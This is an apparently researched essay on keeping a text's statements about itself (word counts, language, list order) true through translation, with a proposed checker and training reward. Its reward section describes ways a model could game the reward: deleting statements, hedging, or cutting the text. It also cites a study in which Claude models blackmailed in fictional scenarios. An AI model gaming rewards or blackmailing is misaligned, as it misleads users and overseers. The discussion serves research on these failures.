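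They tested four models on tasks derived from a single 120-page document. In one test, each model answered 20 questions about the document's structure. A correct answer earned up to five points, minus one for every 10,000 tokens the model used. Three of the four scored higher with .tmu than with LaTeX, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 87 with .tmu and 90 with LaTeX. A .tmu file records, for example, that a section is number 5.1 and starts on page 13, whereas a model reading LaTeX source has to work this out.

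The merging test is more relevant to self-descriptions. Each model had to combine a file of theorems with a file of proofs that cited them, putting every proof under its theorem. A successful merge could earn 20 points, or 10 if it took two attempts. The model lost two points for each reference that appeared as "??", and more for using many tokens or the wrong style. All four models scored higher with .tmu. But there were only four merges and one file-creation task. The combined score also doesn't show how many references broke, and a reference to the wrong theorem would not have appeared as "??".

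Liu and colleagues also gave the models 20 faulty documents to repair, three of which had references to labels that didn't exist. The models fixed every .tmu document, usually with fewer tokens than they needed for LaTeX. The .tmu error messages located faults more precisely than the LaTeX ones, which may explain part of the advantage.

A fair test of live links would give the same model two versions of the same document, one with live links and one with plain-text references, and count the wrong references after each edit. Plain text might do better when the model only has to read, because every number is already on the page, but live links should do better when sections move.

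Structured elements such as automatic numbering help only if the model preserves them. Park and colleagues point out that numbers typed by hand in Word can look exactly like an automatically numbered list but won't update when someone adds an item. Jiang and colleagues found that models often turned structured parts of a file into plain text.

A document that mixes automatic and typed numbers can be worse than one where every number is typed. The garden notice went wrong because its list renumbered automatically while its typed reference to "item 2" stayed the same. If someone had typed the list numbers too, deleting the alcohol item would have left a list that started at 2, but "item 2" would still have meant bicycles.

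## Training and checking for true self-descriptions

Comparing a translation with its source is a good way to check most sentences, but it can give the wrong result for a self-description. In the applicant's translated letter, "Cette lettre compte 300 mots" matches the English word for word and translates back to exactly what she wrote, "This letter has 300 words", although the French letter has 345. If the French sentence is corrected to say 345, the comparison could reject it because the number no longer matches the English.

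### What comparison with the source rewards

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used back-translation to check the translations in *XIFBench*, a test of how well models follow instructions in six languages. They used Google Translate to translate 558 English instructions into Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Their annotators were not native speakers of the last four, so GPT-4o checked the translations. For each requirement in an instruction, such as a limit of two sentences per section, GPT-4o found the matching words in the original, in the translation and in a machine translation back into English. It then rated how well the translation kept the meaning on a scale of 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark.

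Very few requirements failed. The main text reports a failure rate of 0.29%, while the breakdown by language ranges from 0.31% for Chinese to 1.39% for Arabic. The procedure suited the material because Li and colleagues had already excluded requirements that depend on a particular language, including word counts, capital letters and alliteration. A limit of two sentences per section means much the same in Swahili as in English.

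If someone applied this procedure to the applicant's letter and included the word count in the check, "300 mots" should score 5, the mark for complete semantic accuracy, and "345 mots" would probably fail. Training a translation model on such scores would teach it to leave false counts unchanged.

Automatic translation metrics can have the same blind spot. Some compare a translation with a human one, and others use only the source and the translation. In WMT, an annual machine translation competition, programs score translated segments and detect the ones without errors, a task that *Pterodactyl* (2026) addresses. A segment is often a single sentence or paragraph. A program that receives only "This letter has 300 words" and its French version cannot count the words in the French letter, so it would probably mark the segment as error-free.

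Checking whether the source supports each sentence of a summary can also miss false self-descriptions. "This report has twelve pages" passes because the source states it, even if the summary fills half a page.

Comparison with the source is still necessary, because a sentence can be true of the target text and unrelated to what the author wrote. But this comparison shows only whether the translation matches the source. Checking whether the sentence is true of the target text requires measuring that text.

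### A check that measures the target text

A check for self-descriptions could run as follows:

1. Find the self-descriptions in the source and in the target. The assistant may have dropped some or added its own.
2. Classify each one by the property it states. Set aside any that should keep their original wording, such as those in quoted evidence.
3. Compute the property from the target text. Compute it from the source too, in case the statement was false from the start.
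4. Compare the result with the statement.
5. Repair the statement, or the text it describes, if they disagree.
6. Go back to step 3 and check everything again, because a repair can change a count or break another statement.

Suppose the organizer of a dinner writes this message, in which every self-description is true:

> Ce message est en français et compte 26 mots. Les trois plats de samedi sont, par ordre alphabétique : canard, gâteau, poisson. Le deuxième contient des noix.

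She asks an assistant for an English version to send to other guests, and it produces a literal one:

> This message is in French and has 26 words. Saturday's three dishes are, in alphabetical order, duck, cake and fish. The second one contains nuts.

The English has 25 words. The table follows the five self-descriptions through three rounds of repair.

| Statement | Literal version | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
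|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in French" | False | "in English": true | True | True |
| "26 words" | False (25) | "25 words": true | False (24) | "24 words": true |
| "three dishes" | True | True | True | True |
| "in alphabetical order" | False | List sorted: true | True | True |
| "The second one" | Cake: right | Duck: wrong | "The cake": right | Right |

Sorting the list in round 1 makes the statement about its order true, but it also moves the nut warning from the cake to the duck. A guest with an allergy could now avoid the duck and eat the cake. Round 2 replaces the pointer with the name of the dish, which is one word shorter, so the count becomes false again. The message that comes out of round 3 is true throughout:

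> This message is in English and has 24 words. Saturday's three dishes are, in alphabetical order, cake, duck and fish. The cake contains nuts.

A comparison with the French would favor the literal version, although three of its statements are false.

The assistant could have corrected the count only once by leaving it until the other repairs were done. It also needs a limit on the number of rounds, because in some texts every correction creates a new error, as in a notice with no correct way to spell out its own word count. When it reaches the limit, it can switch to digits or tell the user.

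### What a program can compute

A verifier can count words, letters and list items, test whether a list is in alphabetical order, and confirm that a document has a section 4. Each check needs a rule, and the rule can depend on the language. French typography puts a space before a colon, so a program that splits the dinner message at spaces counts the colon as a word and gets 27. Swedish alphabetical order puts "ä" near the end, while German dictionaries file it with "a".

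Programs that identify languages are usually reliable on a full paragraph but less so on a short sentence or a text that mixes languages. A program needs the print layout to check "page 3 of 5", because the words alone don't determine where pages end.

Other properties can only be checked by reading the text. If an essay promises three arguments and runs them together in ordinary paragraphs, a reader has to decide where one argument ends and the next begins. A reader also has to decide whether a reference to section 4 leads to the section the author meant. The checker can use a language model as a judge for these statements. Finding the self-descriptions also requires a judge, since they have no fixed wording.

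The checker needs a record of the text's history, not just the text itself, to verify a few statements, such as "written by hand" or "last updated on 4 May".

A judge probably does better with narrow questions. In another part of XIFBench, GPT-4o judged models' answers by replying yes or no to a separate question about each requirement, and human annotators agreed with 94.7% of its decisions. When it gave each answer a single mark out of ten, agreement was 60.9%. The real difference is probably smaller, because the annotators could read GPT-4o's observations while deciding whether to agree, and Li and colleagues counted any mark above five as meeting every requirement. But a person can also easily check the reply to a narrow question such as "Does this essay give exactly three reasons?"

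### When the judge receives an incomplete list

A natural way to check is to have one model list the self-descriptions and another judge them. An experiment on a different kind of error gives some reason to doubt that the judge would notice a self-description in the text if the list missed it.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether model judges detect when an answer cites a document that is no longer in force. The study used RFCs, the documents that specify internet standards, because their publisher records which have replaced which. Each of the 48 faulty answers cited an RFC that already had a replacement on the date in question. The judge received the answer and the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. The researchers had removed sentences that stated the replacement, so the judge had to infer it.

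In some conditions the judge also received a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught for each way of presenting the damaged record.

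| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labeled an unverified note | With a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though the judges had the same two documents in both cases. In most of the misses, the judge made no comment. Gemini passed 23 of the 24 answers this way. The statement "No replacement recorded" was true of the damaged record but helped little. The same drop appeared when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, although 12 replacements were in both halves.

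A warning that the record had gaps brought back most of the catches for three judges, but also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 answers citing an older RFC that a newer one had updated without replacing. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of these outdated when it had only the texts, none when it had the "in force" line, and 8 again when it had the warning. It seems to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

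Trusting the record was not foolish. Nothing told the judges that it was incomplete, and when it was right, it prevented false alarms.

The study applies to self-descriptions only by analogy. Whether an RFC is in force depends on its relation to another document, and the judges inferred it partly from how similar the two looked, without having to count anything. The two rounds of deletion covered 36 different replacements from one collection, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a list of self-descriptions with one missing resembles a record with one replacement missing, and a judge might take a missing entry in either as a sign that nothing is wrong. A cautious checker would therefore have one judge read the target text without the list, and would count false alarms as well as errors caught.

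Shah and colleagues also counted a problem as caught only when the judge gave the right reason. This mattered most for correct answers. Claude objected to 19 of the 48 answers that cited the new document, but never said the document was out of date. A judge of self-descriptions should likewise have to quote the statement and give the value it found. Otherwise a vague complaint about the translation's style could be counted as catching a wrong word count.

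### A reward and its loophole

The same check could supply a training signal. In the design proposed here, a program inserts true self-descriptions into ordinary texts and keeps a list of them. The model translates, shortens or edits each text, and the training software rewards it when the statements that remain are true. Planting the statements makes them easy to find, but the software should also look for any that the model adds, such as "Here is a summary in 50 words".

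If a text has N planted statements and F of them are false in the target, the simplest reward is 1 − F/N. Suppose a text has five planted statements and a literal translation makes three false. The literal version earns 0.4 and a careful repair earns 1. But a version that deletes all five statements also earns 1, because nothing false is left. Deleting is much easier than counting and repairing, so the model would probably learn to delete.

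The reward therefore has to penalize lost information. Let L be the number of statements that readers needed and the model removed, and let c be the penalty for losing one. The reward becomes 1 − (F + cL)/N. If readers needed all five statements and c is 0.5, deleting everything gets a reward of 0.5 and careful repair still gets 1. There should be no penalty for deleting statements that readers don't need, so whoever prepares the texts has to mark which statements readers need.

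Setting c too high causes a different problem. Suppose a model can't count exactly and thinks its number has a probability p of being right. Keeping the statement costs 1 − p on average, and deleting it costs c, so keeping it pays whenever p is greater than 1 − c. If c is 0.5, the model does best by stating any count that is more likely right than wrong. If c is 0.2, it should be more than 80% sure. If c is 1, a wild guess is always at least as good as leaving the number out. The cost of an omission should be well below the cost of a falsehood, but above zero. (A model that can run a counting program rarely has to guess.)

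The model could also earn the reward with little effort by changing "300 words" to "fewer than 10,000 words", which is true but useless. Or it could attribute every statement to the original, so that it never has to measure the translation. Both should count as partial failures when the reader needed an exact figure for the new text.

A subtler trick is to change the text to fit the statement. A model could keep "300 mots" true by cutting the French letter from 345 words to 300, removing some of the applicant's experience. The reward therefore also needs a score for translation quality. If that score compares the translation with the source, it would be lower when the model corrects the number, so the software should blank out the self-descriptions in both texts before computing it.

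The training set also needs cases where the model must keep the original wording. When the German student writes that her essay has 500 words, the translation should update the number if she is submitting the English version herself, but keep it if a teacher is quoting the essay as evidence. The best training cases would come in pairs like this, with the same sentence in two settings, because a model that always or never updates the number would get only one of them right. Pairs can also include sentences that only look like self-descriptions, such as a word limit on a form or a remark about the length of another document.

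Finally, the reward can also depend on what the model tells the user. If the model reports changing 300 to 345, a program can check that both numbers are right. A model that makes the correct change without reporting it should get a lower reward.

### Whether the model would learn the general aim

A model could do well in this training by learning a narrow rule, such as "recount the words whenever a letter states its word count". It might then still write "four reasons" above a list of two. The training is meant to teach the model to avoid misleading readers of the new text, even in cases the training never covered.

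Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a similar gap between passing a test and learning its purpose. They tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional situations where a model could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving ethically in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of these examples it fell to about 1%.

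A quite different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, did as well as that larger set with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behavior. Training directly on cases like the test had improved test scores but not the results of held-out audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

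For self-descriptions, this suggests including the reasons in the training examples. An example could explain why the applicant's number changed and the student's stayed the same. Other examples could have the model advise a human translator who is unsure what to do with "This letter has 300 words". As with the ethical advice, the model would be explaining the principle without doing the task.

The analogy is loose because blackmail and a wrong word count are very different failures, and because Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with two Claude models that are now old. They also think it is sensible to train directly on some narrow faults, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). Wrong word counts in translated letters may be such a fault, and a developer who wants to fix only those could train on them alone.

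What a model learns from examples may also depend on what it was trained on beforehand. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, before the usual alignment training. Models given different documents could end up with different values even when their alignment training was identical. A set of corrected letters fits both "make the number match the text" and "don't mislead the reader". Documents that explain the second principle might make a model more likely to learn it. The student's essay would show whether it had, because the two principles lead to different results there.

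There is also evidence that optimizing for tests can generalize well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tuned their methods on public benchmarks, but the best methods also reduced the failures on a held-out benchmark, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Each method had to do well on several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged tricks that work on only one. For self-descriptions, this suggests training on many properties and many kinds of transformation, not just on word counts in translation.

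Nobody can yet predict which result to expect. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists generalization among the current research topics of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, and describes a growing need to anticipate how training will shape models' alignment. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model's written reasoning may therefore not show whether it noticed a self-description or counted anything, so a test has to examine the text it delivers.

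### A small paired test

A direct test could begin with 100 short English letters and notices, each containing one true self-description that readers need. Forty could state their word count, 30 could state their language, and 30 could say that a list is in alphabetical order. The testers would translate each text literally into French and replace any whose self-description happened to stay true in the translation.

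Each text would have a second version in which the same statement describes another document. "This letter has 300 words" would become "My enclosed essay has 300 words", and a translator should keep the 300 in the second version. These versions would show whether a model changes every number near the word "words".

The model would translate each self-describing text twice, in separate conversations. One request would be plain, such as "Please translate this letter into French. I'm sending it tomorrow." The other would add "Make sure that whatever it says about itself is true of the French version." Including the twins, each model would produce 300 translations.

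| Text | Request | Correct result | Likely cause of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-describing | Plain | True of the French text, and the user knows of the change | Not noticing, measuring badly or rewriting badly |
| Self-describing | With the extra sentence | The same | Measuring badly or rewriting badly |
| Twin | Plain | Statement unchanged in meaning | Overcorrection |

Comparing the two requests is the most informative part. If a model got 30 texts right with the plain request and 90 with the extra sentence, its main problem would be noticing the self-descriptions. If it got 30 right both times, telling it to look for them would not help, but a counting tool might.

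A program could check the word counts, languages and alphabetical order, using a published rule for what counts as a word. People would sort the other results by whether the statement is true of the French text, attributed to the English original, missing or false, because a single pass rate would hide these differences. The testers should separately record whether the user was told what the model had changed.

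With 100 texts, the margin of error on a success rate is at most about ten percentage points. The comparison between requests can detect smaller effects because each text serves as its own control. The exact McNemar test, which Shah and colleagues used, counts only the texts whose result changed. If six changed and all improved, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level.

To find out whether training taught the general aim, the testers would run the test before and after training and add kinds of self-description that the training left out. They could ask a model trained only on translations to summarize a policy that announces four cases, or to excerpt a paragraph that mentions "the table below". They could also ask it to translate the student's essay in both settings. If only the word counts in letters improved, the model would have learned to recount the words in letters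 rather than the general aim.
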